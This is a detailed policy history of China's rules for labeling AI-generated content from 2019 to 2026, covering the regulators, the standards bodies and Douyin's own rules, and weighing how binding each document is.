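# How China's AI content labeling rules were made: platforms, regulators and standards bodies, 2019 to 2026

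## What the labels are and who makes the rules

China requires labels on AI-generated text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes (simulated environments that a user can move through). The companies that run AI generators, the platforms where people post the results, and the people who post them all have labeling duties. There are two labels, one that people can see or hear and one stored in the file for software to read. The current rules took effect on 1 September 2025. Their history goes back to 2019 and involves several government agencies, a standards committee and the large internet companies.

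The two labels work together on Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok. When a user makes a clip with one of Douyin's own AI effects and posts it through a Douyin account, Douyin adds small, semi-transparent text to the lower left corner of the picture. Xiong, in *The Label Mandate*, translates the text as "This work contains AI-generated content." The second label is inside the video file. In a notice of 31 August 2026 on its first year under the current rules, Douyin (抖音, 2026) reported that it adds or updates this hidden label on all AI content posted to the app. The label holds distribution information, such as the platform's name and the number it has given the post. Viewers never see it, but another platform that receives the file can read it and add its own notice.

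The official definitions are in GB 45438-2025 (国家标准化管理委员会, *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法*, 2025), the mandatory national standard that sets the form of the labels. An explicit label is a mark in words, sound or graphics that users can clearly perceive, and its purpose is to alert the public. It may sit on the content or on the screen around it, so a permanent line of text at the bottom of a chatbot window counts. An implicit label is a mark that a company adds to the file's data by technical means and that users do not readily notice. It keeps a record of where the content came from.

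An implicit label can go in a file's metadata or in the content itself, as a digital watermark. Metadata is information stored inside the file in a set format, such as its source and attributes. A photo file's metadata, for example, includes the date and the camera model. A digital watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels of an image or the sound of a recording. (In everyday speech, "watermark" often means a visible logo, which would be an explicit label here.) Software can drop metadata when it converts or re-saves a file, but a watermark stays in the image unless editing destroys it.

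Even so, China makes only the metadata label compulsory. The government encourages watermarks, and the standard permits them but sets no requirements for them. An official of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet and AI content regulator, explained in published answers that hidden labels in plain text and watermarks in multimedia files were still technically difficult, or might add to companies' costs. Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* reproduces the answers in Chinese and English.

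Three more terms recur in the rules. A generation service produces AI content for the public, including through a programming interface that other companies' software can call. A distribution platform is a service where users publish and spread content. Douyin is both. "Deep synthesis" is the older Chinese legal term for using generative algorithms to make or alter text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes, and it includes deepfakes.

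### Who writes the rules

The CAC is central to nearly every document in this history. It is also the office of a Communist Party commission on cybersecurity, so the same institution appears under two names in the 2025 texts. The CAC signed the government's labeling rules, while the foreword of the national standard lists the party office as the body that proposed the standard and is in charge of it. The CAC also gives platforms direct instructions. In May 2026 it told all video platforms to offer six tags, including one for AI-generated content, and to make users pick one before posting, according to state broadcaster 央视新闻's report *六类标注必选其一 短视频溯源监管再加码* (2026).

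Three other agencies signed the Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content (the 2025 Measures) with the CAC. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the telecommunications and internet industries. The Ministry of Public Security runs the police, whose interest in AI content is mostly rumors and fraud. Geopolitechs recounts a case that the ministry's cybersecurity bureau announced on 14 March 2025, the day the Measures came out. A user surnamed Xu had used an AI writing feature to generate a false story about a celebrity's gambling losses, and received eight days of administrative detention.

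The third co-signer, the National Radio and Television Administration, supervises broadcasting and online drama and writes labeling rules for its own field. In June 2026 it asked for comments on draft rules for micro-dramas, series of very short episodes made mostly for phones, as reported in IT之家's *国家广播电视总局：使用 AI 技术生成、制作的微短剧应在明显位置添加提示标识* (2026). The final rules took effect on 1 September 2026 and require a notice in every episode made with AI, according to the news agency 香港中通社's report *中國9月起施行新規* (2026). Each of the four agencies enforces the 2025 Measures within its own remit.

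TC260 is China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. It works under the Standardization Administration of China, which issues national standards together with the State Administration for Market Regulation. Older documents use the committee's former name, the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee. The foreword to the 2025 standard does not mention TC260, but Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) credits TC260 and the market regulator with finalizing the text. Both can be true, since one body can propose a standard and another do the technical work.

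The large platforms write rules too. Douyin, which belongs to ByteDance, is the main case, but Kuaishou, Tencent, Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and Weibo also decide how their users declare AI content and what the notice looks like. A platform can also publish a technical format in the hope that others will use it. Douyin tried this in May 2023, when it called for a unified data standard across the industry (Global Times, *Douyin asks publishers to clearly mark AI-generated content*, 2023). A year later, Douyin's published standard had yet to be adopted across the industry in China, according to Feng's *TikTok automatically tags external AI-generated content*.

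### How binding each document is

Chinese legal documents have a fixed order of rank. Laws, passed by the national legislature or its standing committee, rank highest, and the Cybersecurity Law is the most important here. Administrative regulations, issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, rank second. Departmental rules, issued by ministries and agencies such as the CAC, rank below those. They bind companies directly and can set limited penalties of their own, such as warnings and modest fines. The deep synthesis provisions are a departmental rule, which the CAC and two ministries released in December 2022 and which took effect on 10 January 2023. Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok sister app Douyin issues new rules for AI-generated content* gives the same dates.

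Despite their prominence, the 2025 Measures rank below a departmental rule. In its published answers, the CAC calls them a *guifanxing wenjian*, or "normative document", the term for official texts at this lower level. China's Administrative Penalty Law does not allow a normative document to create penalties. The English version in Geopolitechs omits the term "normative document", so someone who reads only the translation could mistake the Measures for a new regulation.

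The Measures rely on existing law for their legal force. AGORA's English text of the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) ties the explicit label to Article 17 of the deep synthesis provisions and the implicit label to Article 16, and leaves violations to existing laws, regulations and rules. Legally, the Measures mostly explain how to perform a duty that companies already had.

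National standards form a separate track. A mandatory standard has the prefix GB, and a company may not offer a service that fails to meet it. A recommended standard has the prefix GB/T, and companies may ignore it unless a law or contract makes it binding. The labeling standard, GB 45438-2025, is mandatory, but Xiong misprints its number as GB/T 45438-2025, which would make it optional. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* puts the authority of a mandatory standard close to that of law, and argues that compliance staff may find it more useful than legal provisions because it contains the technical detail. That seems right for labeling, where the Measures require a "conspicuous" mark and the standard gives the minimum height of the letters.

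Some parts of the mandatory standard GB 45438-2025 are not binding. The Standardization Administration of China (国家标准化管理委员会) marks only one of the standard's six appendices, on the metadata format, as normative. The other five, including the sample pictures of labels, are for information.

TC260's practice guides are not binding, but the committee can produce them quickly. It released a draft of its first guide on labeling generative AI content on 8 August 2023, with comments due by 11 August, according to Akin Gump's *Technical Committee Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* (2023). The final version followed on 25 August, seventeen days after the draft, according to Inside Privacy's *Labeling of AI-Generated Content* (2023). The mandatory standard took more than five months to go from public draft to approval. Guides now supplement that standard. Li Qiangzhi of the China Academy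 of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, counted seven that support the 2025 Measures in his September 2025 commentary on 环球网, *以内容标识化解治理困境,筑牢“人工智能+”行动安全底座*.

Industry associations can publish "group standards", which companies adopt by choice. For example, 中国电子信息行业联合会, a federation of electronics and information firms, published *人工智能生成合成内容标识管理能力要求* (2025), which sets requirements for how well a company manages its labeling.

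A platform rule has no legal force beyond the contract between the platform and its users, but it may still be the first rule to affect a creator in daily life. Douyin revised its AI content rules for local-business promotions shortly before 4 December 2026. 紫牛新闻's *抖音生活服务升级AIGC创作规范，倡导真人真实探店、真心分享、真诚种草* (2026) lists penalties ranging from a warning, through reduced reach and lost credit points, to limits on posting, all of which Douyin can impose without a court or agency acting first.

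### The documents in order, 2019 to 2026

| Date | Document | Issuer | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019; in force 1 January 2020 | Provisions on online audio and video information services | CAC, culture ministry, broadcasting regulator | Normative document |
| December 2021; in force 1 March 2022 | Provisions on algorithmic recommendation | CAC, industry and public security ministries, market regulator | Departmental rule |
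| December 2022; in force 10 January 2023 | Provisions on deep synthesis | CAC, industry and public security ministries | Departmental rule |
| 9 May 2023 | Platform rules on AI-generated content | Douyin | Platform rule |
| 11 May 2023 | Watermark and metadata specification (the Douyin specification) | Douyin | None; private technical format |
| July 2023; in force 15 August 2023 | Interim Measures for generative AI services | CAC and six other agencies | Departmental rule |
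| 25 August 2023 | Practice guide on labeling generative AI content | TC260 | Non-binding |
| September 2024 | Drafts of the labeling Measures and the mandatory standard | CAC | None; drafts for comment |
| 28 February 2025; in force 1 September 2025 | GB 45438-2025, labeling method | Market regulator and Standardization Administration | Mandatory national standard |
| 7 March 2025; in force 1 September 2025 | 2025 Measures | CAC, industry and public security ministries, broadcasting regulator | Normative document |
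| March 2025 | Practice guide on codes for service providers | TC260 | Non-binding |
| 25 August 2025 | T/CFEII 0024-2025, label management | Electronics industry federation | Group standard, voluntary |
| 1 September 2025 | Notice on upgraded AI labeling functions | Douyin | Platform rule |
| May 2026 | Six compulsory tags for short videos | CAC | Regulator's instruction to platforms |
| May 2026 | Rules on the use of content labels | Douyin | Platform rule |
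| In force 1 September 2026 | Measures on micro-dramas | Broadcasting regulator (issuer of the draft) | Binding government measures |
| By 4 December 2026 | Revised AI content rules for local-business promotions | Douyin | Platform rule |

Some dates in the table differ from those commonly given. Commentators, including Inside Privacy (2025), often date both the Measures and the standard to 14 March 2025 because the CAC published them that day, but the texts bear the earlier dates shown in the table. People also tend to confuse Douyin's two documents of May 2023. MLex's *ByteDance's Chinese app Douyin issues standards for use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023) covered the rules for users on 9 May, and the specification followed two days later.

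Private rulemaking is when companies or industry groups write rules or technical formats that have no legal force of their own. Whether China's labeling rules began this way, with the state adopting them later, may have different answers for the duty to label and the format of the label. Douyin had a metadata format three months before TC260 drafted its first guide and 21 months before the national standard. But the deep synthesis provisions had already been in force for four months when Douyin's format appeared, and Douyin based its user rules on them, according to South China Morning Post's *TikTok’s Chinese sibling Douyin asks creators on the platform to label content*.

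Dates can show who acted first, but showing that the state adopted a company's work takes more evidence, such as matching data fields or a record of who sat on the drafting team. A company that acts before a rule appears may already be following the regulator's instructions. For example, 央视新闻 reported that before the CAC required the six short-video tags in May 2026, it had guided twelve platforms, including Douyin, through a trial that began in March.

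## From face-swap apps to a legal duty to label, 2019 to 2023

Deepfakes became a public issue in China in February 2019, when an internet user known as "Face Change Bro" posted an altered clip from the 1994 television drama *Legend of the Condor Heroes*. The user had used AI to replace the face of the actress Athena Chu with that of another star, Yang Mi. The clip went viral, and viewers argued about copyright, actors' incomes and ethics. Within two days the user had removed it and apologized. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) follows the deep synthesis rules back to this episode. Matt Sheehan, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, takes a finished rule apart and traces each piece to the events and people behind it.

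The first official response protected the people whose faces were used. In April 2019 a subcommittee of the national legislature, which was already debating the civil code, announced changes to the code's section on likeness rights, a person's control over the use of their own image. The changes banned infringement through "information technology fabrication". The subcommittee explained that "some ministries" had asked it to deal with face-swapping. The new wording gave Yang Mi a possible claim, but it didn't require anyone to tell viewers that a clip was fake.

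In August 2018 *Science and Technology Daily* ran the first state-media article to mention deepfakes, about a project at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to identify fake videos. Sheehan found that almost all the early coverage cited American research, and the *Beijing Youth Daily* report on Face Change Bro pointed readers to a Carnegie video. Chinese journalists were already covering the foreign debate when a domestic deepfake went viral.

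The CAC's first move on labels in 2019 was a set of draft data security measures, published on 28 May and translated by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, as *China’s New Draft ‘Data Security Management Measures’* (2019). Article 24 would have required companies that use AI or big data to write news, blog posts, forum posts or comments automatically to mark the result clearly with the word "synthesized" (合成). Article 23 had a similar rule for personalized news and advertising, with the words "targeted recommendation". So the CAC was already considering fixed verbal labels as a general remedy for content that algorithms write or select, three months before the face-swap app that is usually credited with prompting the labeling rules.

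Zao, a face-swapping app, came out in August 2019 and within days topped the downloads in Apple's Chinese app store. Weeks of criticism over privacy and misinformation followed, and the CAC's deputy director took questions from journalists on how to regulate it. New rules came out in November. Sheehan calls them "likely a slapdash response" to the outcry over Zao, an inference from the timing. The CAC's own questions and answers on the rules partly support this inference. They name deepfakes as a technology that concentrates and magnifies existing risks, in a country that then had 759 million online video users, but they do not mention Zao.

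### The first binding duty, January 2020

Regulators signed the 2019 provisions on online audio and video on 18 November, to take effect in the new year. Article 11 requires both services and their users to label audio or video "in a conspicuous manner" if it is "not real" and they use deep learning, virtual reality or similar new technology to make, publish or spread it. The same article bans the use of these technologies for fake news, so labeling a fabricated news report does not make it lawful.

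Article 12 also requires platforms to use technology to detect audio and video that is not real. If they find an item without the required label, they must stop spreading it at once and may resume only once it is labeled. Article 14 requires platforms to write compliance with the provisions into their user agreements, so from January 2020 a video platform that told its users to follow the labeling rule was carrying out an instruction from the state.

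The provisions do not cover text or still pictures. Reuters' *China announces new rules for online video and audio content* (2019) described a duty to mark any use of AI or virtual reality, but Article 11 applies only to content that is "not real", a phrase the provisions do not define. A genuine recording with a noise filter would presumably not need a label. Sheehan finds the scope vague, "perhaps intentionally so". The provisions themselves set no fine for a missing label, and Article 18 refers violations to the Cybersecurity Law and other existing texts.

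### Industry work on deepfakes before 2023

Companies discussed deepfakes with the regulator from early on, mostly because the regulator had arranged it. In early 2019 the CAC told the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance to set up a "Cyberspace Technical Committee" on AI and online content. Several ministries had prompted the alliance's creation in 2017, and it brings together private and state-owned companies, universities and government bodies. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology runs the alliance in practice. The academy led the committee with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and leading platform companies attended the committee's workshops.

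Sheehan reconstructs the committee's first year from a slide deck that the alliance posted in 2020. Work on recommendation algorithms went furthest. The committee drafted a self-discipline pledge for companies, along with technical requirements that became a certification scheme by 2020. It was still collecting information on deepfakes. In January 2020 it asked companies to describe any software they had for making or detecting deepfakes and to send in recommendations. It also began drafting a method for evaluating detectors and built a prototype system for managing fabricated video, though little is known about the prototype.

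As Sheehan describes it, none of this deepfake work required anyone to label anything, and the call for examples went out after the state's labeling duty had been signed into force. His history mentions no platform or association rule from before 2023 that required labels on synthetic media. That is weak evidence that none existed, because he is writing about state regulation and could easily have missed a platform's user rules.

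Article 5 of the 2019 provisions encourages internet industry organizations to set up industry standards and codes of conduct. Article 5 of the algorithm recommendation provisions and Article 5 of the deep synthesis provisions contain nearly the same sentence.

### Tencent and the term "deep synthesis"

In 2019 Chinese officials and journalists used "deepfake" (深度伪造, literally "deep forgery"). The 2022 rules use "deep synthesis" (深度合成) instead. The new term goes back to Tencent, the company behind WeChat. Tencent also owns streaming platforms, a film studio and a large games business, all of which could use AI-generated content, so it had reason to worry about a crackdown.

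The Tencent Research Institute, the company's in-house policy think tank, published a report on AI-generated content in May 2020. The report criticized "deepfake" as an "amateur and unscientific" name for the whole field, said the term gave useful technology a bad reputation, and proposed "deep synthesis" as a neutral replacement. It described possible uses in entertainment, education and healthcare, and also covered fraud, misinformation and election interference. After reviewing American and European bills and China's rules, it advised governments to be tolerant and not to rush.

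Good evidence suggests that the term came from this report. According to Sheehan, "deep synthesis" had never appeared in Chinese state media before the report and came into some use over the next eighteen months. The Communist Party's Central Committee still wrote "deepfakes" in December 2020, when it listed subjects that needed new rules. In January 2022, the CAC published a draft with "deep synthesis" in its title.

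In August 2021 the CAC published draft rules on recommendation algorithms, which refer to "algorithm-generated and synthesized information" and never to deep synthesis. Sheehan believes the same CAC bureau drafted both these rules and the deep synthesis rules. If he is right, the bureau may have settled on the term "deep synthesis" only in the last months of 2021, though the August draft may simply have had no need for it.

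Sheehan writes that it "remains a mystery" how the term got from Tencent's report into a CAC draft. Tencent's government relations staff may have pushed for it, or the drafters may have picked up a word already in use. He is more confident in the same paper's summary, which describes companies "successfully nudging" regulators toward the new term, and in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023), which says Tencent "managed to introduce and popularize" it. The cautious version fits the evidence better, because although Tencent very probably put the term into circulation, no document or interview that Sheehan cites shows Tencent persuading the CAC to use it.

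Companies may have influenced the draft rules, but the CAC's account of the drafting does not show that they did. Creemers (2022), in *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)*, reproduces the account in Chinese below an English translation of the draft. According to the account, CAC staff visited companies, research institutes and universities to study the technology, then held a series of seminars with technical and legal experts. The CAC names no company at either stage, and it lists only research institutes and universities for the seminars.

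Tencent may also have broadened the scope of the rules unintentionally. Regulators had been worried mainly about face-swapping, but Tencent's report discussed many other kinds of AI-generated media to show how useful the technology could be. The CAC's definition was just as broad and included text generation and image enhancement. Sheehan suggests that the report may have backfired, but he also allows that regulators may have planned broad rules all along. The data security draft of May 2019 supports the second explanation, because it shows that the CAC already wanted labels on automatically written text a year before Tencent's report.

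The duty to label in Article 11 of the audio and video provisions had been in force for more than four months when Tencent's report came out, so it cannot have come from the report.

Sheehan has much better evidence that journalism influenced a different set of rules, the CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation into the algorithms that set delivery riders' routes and deadlines, drawing on years of research by Chinese sociologists. The CAC's rules then included an article on workers' pay and rest. Advisers who took part in the drafting told Sheehan that the *Renwu* investigation and the outcry over it were the reason. He reports no comparable testimony for "deep synthesis" or for any of the labeling articles.

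### A check inside the feed, March 2022

The next binding text, the algorithm recommendation provisions, was about recommendation feeds, search and ranking. It also covers labels because Article 2 defines recommendation technology broadly, including algorithms that generate or synthesize content alongside those that personalize, rank, filter and dispatch.

Under Article 9, a service that discovers AI-generated information without a conspicuous label must add one before the information can spread further. This requirement covers text and pictures as well as the audio and video covered by the 2019 provisions. It applies only once a service discovers such content, however, and the article does not specify how a service should recognize it.

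The labeling sentence did not change between the draft and the final text. English readers may think it did, because DigiChina's translation of the draft, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021), omits the word "conspicuous", which is in the Chinese original. The draft set a fine of 5,000 to 30,000 yuan for a company that refused to correct the problem or whose case was serious. The final Article 31 raised the fine to between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, for cases where higher-ranking law has no penalty of its own. That sum is trivial for a company the size of ByteDance, and the power in the same article to suspend updates to a service matters more.

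### The deep synthesis provisions, Articles 16 to 18

The rules of 2019 and early 2022 mainly concern content that is being distributed. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022) require the service that generates content to label it when it is made. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published a draft of these deep synthesis provisions on 28 January 2022, approved the final text on 3 November and signed it with two ministries on 25 November. The text went online on 11 December, a month before taking effect.

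Article 23 of the deep synthesis provisions lists the technologies they cover, including chatbots and text generators, synthetic speech, generated music, face generation and face-swapping, image enhancement and repair, and digital reconstruction of people and scenes. It also distinguishes providers, which offer deep synthesis services, from technical supporters, which supply the technology behind those services. Many duties, such as care with training data, apply to both, but Articles 16 and 17 mention only providers.

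Article 16 applies to everything people generate or edit with a service, whether or not anyone could mistake it for something real. The provider must take "technical measures" to add a mark that does not interfere with use, so a generated landscape and a sharpened family photograph both need one. The provider must also keep logs as other laws require.

Today's implicit label originated in this requirement, although the wording is looser than most summaries suggest. The Chinese word *biaoshi* (标识) means a mark or label, not specifically the digital watermark Sheehan describes, so an entry in the file's metadata would also qualify. The article doesn't require the mark to be hidden, so a small logo in a corner could qualify if it did not get in the user's way. The word "traceable" appeared in the draft but not in the article.

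**Article 17** is about the label that people notice. It lists five kinds of service:

- text services that imitate a person, such as chatbots and AI writing tools
- synthetic or imitated voices, and edits that significantly change a speaker's identity
- generated, swapped or manipulated faces and manipulated postures, in images or video
- realistic scenes that a user can enter or interact with
- any other service that generates content or significantly changes it

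If such a service "may cause confusion or misidentification" among the public, the provider must put a conspicuous label in a "reasonable position or area" of the content to disclose the use of deep synthesis.

The fifth item is so broad that almost any generator fits the list, so whether a service must label its output depends mostly on the test of confusion. A service that makes photorealistic portraits of people who do not exist clearly meets that test. An app that turns holiday photos into cartoons is a harder case, because it changes the picture a great deal but few viewers would mistake the result for a photograph. The provisions do not define confusion or set a procedure for assessing it, so in practice the provider judges first and the regulator may disagree later.

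Services outside this group need not add a conspicuous label themselves, but they must offer a function for adding one and tell users that they may use it. The tool that sharpens old photographs probably belongs in this category. It counts as deep synthesis and has to add the Article 16 mark, but the visible label is up to the user.

Article 17 lets users decide whether to add a visible label where the provider need not add one, whereas the 2019 audio and video provisions bound users directly. Those provisions remained in force, so a user who posted a fake video without a label could still be in breach of them.

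Article 18 bans all organizations and individuals from using technical means to delete, alter or conceal the marks required by Articles 16 and 17. It covers a user who crops out a visible label with editing software and a company that sells a tool for stripping metadata. Because the article does not mention intent, a literal reading might also cover a platform whose upload process drops metadata when it compresses a video, though a regulator could hardly have punished every such platform in 2023.

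The penalties are narrower than the ban. Article 22 makes providers and technical supporters liable under existing laws and administrative regulations, with heavier punishment for serious consequences. An ordinary user who removes a label, however, faces official punishment under the article only if the act also breaks public order law or criminal law. Otherwise, the service can warn the user or close the account.

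### What changed between the draft and the final text

The labeling articles changed a good deal between January and November 2022.

| Point | Draft, January 2022 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Who must label | Providers, a term that included technical suppliers | Providers only |
| Mark on all output | In the content, so that the provider can identify and trace it (Article 13) | By "technical measures", with no place or purpose given (Article 16) |
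| When a conspicuous label is compulsory | For all listed services (Article 14) | For listed services that may confuse the public (Article 17) |
| Position of that label | Set separately for each medium | A "reasonable position or area" |
| Unlabeled content | Provider must stop spreading it until it has a label (Article 15) | No such article |
| Removing labels | No ban | Banned for everyone (Article 18) |
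| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Article 22) | None of its own (Article 22) |

Most of the changes made compliance easier for companies. The confusion test probably mattered most, because it replaced a flat rule with a judgment each provider makes about its own product. Dropping the duty to stop unlabeled content mattered less than it seems, since the feed rules and the 2019 provisions already contained similar duties. Only the ban on removing labels made the final text clearly stricter.

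Sheehan examines the change of name and scope at length but does not trace the labeling amendments to anyone. He describes how, between draft and final text, the CAC takes comments from companies, experts and the public, and then sends a revised version around the ministries. The confusion test could have come from either step.

The draft's goal for tracing, which Creemers translates as content that can be "self-identified and traced", is easy to misread. The Chinese phrase most naturally means that the provider should be able to recognize and trace its own output. If a generated video caused trouble, the company could confirm that it had made the video and look up the user in its logs. Even the stricter draft did not ask companies to make marks that others could read.

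The draft was more specific than the final text about where and how the label should appear. It called for a label near the note on the article's source for text, a spoken notice or something similar for audio, and a label in an obvious place for images, video and virtual scenes. The final text replaced all this with one phrase, and Article 4 of the 2025 Measures went back to separate positions for each medium. The CAC had therefore proposed fitting the label to the medium more than fifteen months before Douyin published its specification, though its draft lacked the sizes, durations and exact wording an engineer would have needed to build a label.

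### ChatGPT and the generative AI rules of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the CAC and the ministries signed the deep synthesis provisions. On paper, the provisions already covered chatbots. The first item in Article 17 is "smart dialogue", and a chatbot that people could mistake for a person would need a conspicuous label. According to Sheehan, CAC officials still considered the provisions insufficient because the drafters had designed them around deepfakes.

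On 11 April 2023, the CAC published *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, which Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated into English. The translation's heading describes the rules on training data and accuracy as novel. Labeling rules already existed, and Sheehan judged that the draft covered "almost the exact same ground" as the deep synthesis provisions, with more emphasis on text and training data.

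The final version, the Interim Measures, followed in July and took effect in August. In *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿* (2023), Cai Peng of the law firm Zhong Lun compared it with the draft line by line and found that the final version imposed more restrained obligations and was more encouraging toward the industry.

The Interim Measures address labeling in one sentence, Article 12, which requires providers to label "images, videos and other generated content" in accordance with the deep synthesis provisions. It adds no new kind of label or test, so companies still have to follow Articles 16 and 17 of those provisions, which require a general mark on all output and a conspicuous label where the public may be confused. Article 12 does not name text, but "other generated content" could include it, and Article 17 already lists chatbots and writing tools.

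The Interim Measures seem to change who has to label. Suppose a company supplies a language model to another company's app through a programming interface. Under the deep synthesis provisions, the supplier seems to be a technical supporter, which has no labeling duty. Article 22 of the Interim Measures counts a company that offers generation through such an interface as a provider, and Article 12 requires providers to label. On that reading, the model supplier has to label too, although it controls neither the app's screen nor what the app does with the output. The Interim Measures do not divide the labeling work between the two companies. They exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

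The penalties stayed light. Where existing law sets no penalty, Article 21 lets regulators warn a company, criticize it publicly or order it to correct the violation, but not fine it. They can suspend the service if the company refuses to comply or the case is serious.

### What the law left open

By August 2023 the duty to label had been binding for more than three and a half years, but none of the four texts specified the label's wording. A provider could choose "AI-generated", "synthesized", an icon or something else, as long as the label was conspicuous. The CAC's data security draft of May 2019 had proposed a fixed word, but only for automatically written text, and the later rules did not adopt it.

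The rules were just as open about the size and position of labels. They required labels to be "conspicuous" but set no minimum height or contrast, and no minimum time on screen for video. A "reasonable position" could be a corner of the frame, the caption underneath or an opening title. Two companies acting in good faith could easily produce labels so different that a viewer who had learned to spot one would miss the other.

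The mark under Article 16 was even less settled. A provider could put it in the metadata or the pixels. Because the provisions list no fields, the mark could record the company's name, a serial number for the file, the model, or only that AI had been involved. The provisions also do not mention encryption or any other protection against forgery, so nothing in them would stop someone from adding a false mark to a genuine photograph.

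These gaps caused the most trouble when content moved between companies. A user might make a video with one company's generator and post it on another company's platform. The law required the generator's company to mark the video, but that company could use a format it had invented and never published. The platform had to add a conspicuous label if it discovered that the video was synthetic, yet the law gave it no way to find or decode the mark. It could run a detector, which would make mistakes, or ask the user, who might lie.

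Private rules could fill some of these gaps, and Article 8 of the deep synthesis provisions requires every provider to write and publish its own management rules and platform conventions. Douyin was already under this obligation when it told creators in May 2023 to "prominently label" AI content, a step covered in *Amid AI Content Boom in China, Douyin Vows Greater Scrutiny*. The provisions did not require anyone to publish a metadata format that other platforms could read.

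## Douyin's 2023 platform rules and metadata specification

On 9 May 2023, Douyin published rules for the people who post on the app, and on 11 May it published its metadata format. *植德人工智能月刊* (2023), an AI newsletter from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree, gives their titles, which translate as "Platform Rules and Industry Initiative on AI-Generated Content" and "Watermark and Metadata Specification for Labeling AI-Generated Content".

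### The eleven points of 9 May

Douyin announced the first document on WeChat. Some of the document's eleven points bind users, some are promises by Douyin, and some are appeals to other companies. The user rules apply to creators, livestream hosts, ordinary users, merchants and advertisers. They cover video, images, text and other AI-generated content, as well as livestreams hosted by digital avatars, according to *Amid AI Content Boom in China, Douyin Vows Greater Scrutiny*.

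Douyin's rules require anyone who publishes AI-generated content to label it prominently, to help other users tell the virtual from the real, "particularly in confusing scenarios" (Global Times's translation). The phrase resembles the confusion test in Article 17 of the deep synthesis provisions, but Douyin requires a label even when the content is unlikely to confuse anyone. An obviously artificial cartoon would therefore need a visible label on Douyin, though a provider could probably leave it without one under Article 17.

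Semafor's *As AI explodes on TikTok, its Chinese counterpart requires labels* (2023) compares Douyin's rule with TikTok's, which was narrower. TikTok's rule, published in March 2023 and effective from 21 April, applied only to synthetic or manipulated media showing "realistic scenes". TikTok was stricter on one point, banning AI depictions of real private individuals outright. Douyin banned content that infringes someone's rights, which does not rule out depictions the person has agreed to.

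*China's TikTok Asks Content Creators to Be Honest About Using AI* (Dou, 2023) reports that Douyin users were to use a label provided by the platform rather than write their own. TikTok users could write "synthetic", "fake" or "altered", among other things, according to Music Business Worldwide.

Publishers are also responsible for the consequences of AI-generated content, however they made it. A user can't answer a complaint by blaming the model.

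The rules on virtual humans go furthest beyond labeling. A virtual human is a computer-generated figure that presents, sings or sells things on screen. Anyone who livestreams as one, or builds an account around one, must register the figure with Douyin, and the person behind it must pass a real-name check. Dou reports that registration began the same day and that Douyin presented it as a way to protect the avatars. Pandaily's *ByteDance’s Douyin Releases 11 Regulations about AIGC on Its Platform* adds that in livestreams a real person must control the registered figure and interact with viewers in real time. Hosts run entirely by AI are therefore not allowed, which would rule out an unattended sales stream even if it were correctly labeled.

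Douyin banned the use of generative AI for content that violates portrait rights or intellectual property, contradicts "scientific common sense", fabricates facts or spreads rumors. Merits & Tree also lists false advertising among the banned uses. Some of these bans repeated existing law. The deep synthesis provisions already prohibited fake news made with the technology, and the civil code protected people against forged images of themselves.

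Rumors were a problem at the time. On 7 May the Gansu provincial government's press office publicized the case of a man surnamed Hong, whom police suspected of inventing a train accident with nine deaths. Hong had collected old news stories and used ChatGPT to rewrite them to get past the duplicate check on Baidu's publishing platform. A labeling rule would be unlikely to have stopped him, since he was already trying to evade the platform's controls.

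Douyin promised a common labeling tool, a register for avatars and a channel for reporting violations. Music Business Worldwide describes the first as tools for users to detect AI-generated content, while Global Times describes an "identification capability" that helps creators label their work. Both are probably translations of the same promise, because the Chinese word *biaoshi* can mean both marking and identifying. The Global Times version makes more sense in a rule about creators' labels.

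In the last part of the document, Douyin called on all generative AI providers to label their output clearly and to adopt a single data or metadata standard, so that other content platforms could recognize that output. The deep synthesis provisions had not set such a standard.

### The legal basis Douyin gave

According to the South China Morning Post, Douyin said its rules were based on the deep synthesis provisions, so it was not claiming to have invented the duty to label. MLex also described the rules as in line with those provisions.

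Douyin's rules match the provisions only loosely, because the provisions require the company that provides the generator to label content, while Douyin required the person who posts it to do so. The user duty in Article 11 of the 2019 audio and video provisions is a closer legal model, but neither the South China Morning Post nor MLex mentions Douyin citing it.

Global Times' *Short video platform Douyin initiates 11 rules to regulate AI-generated content* (2023) quotes an anonymous employee of a large Chinese internet company as saying that the platforms' rules were so far "stricter than the nation's". This is true for users posting AI-generated pictures or text, since the state's 2019 labeling duty for users covered only audio and video. It is wrong for the makers of generators, because the state already required them to label everything their generators produced, while Douyin could only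 ask them to.

### The specification of 11 May

Much less is known about the second document. The law firm Merits & Tree describes it as having watermark rules, metadata rules and answers to common questions, all for publishers of AI-generated content. The firm's summary does not give the watermark's wording, size or position, or list the metadata fields, and these details remain unknown. It is also unknown whether the metadata format had any protection against forgery, such as a cryptographic signature showing who wrote the entry.

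The word "watermark" (水印) in the specification's title could mean a visible mark or a hidden signal. Feng describes the specification as a standard for adding "labels and metadata", which suggests a visible mark as well as metadata. If so, it had the same two layers as today's rules. The small text that Douyin now places in the lower left corner may or may not follow the 2023 design.

The appeal of 9 May is clearer about who was meant to write and read the metadata. Another company's generator would write an entry into the file, and Douyin's software would find it at upload and put a notice on the video, provided the entry was still in the file.

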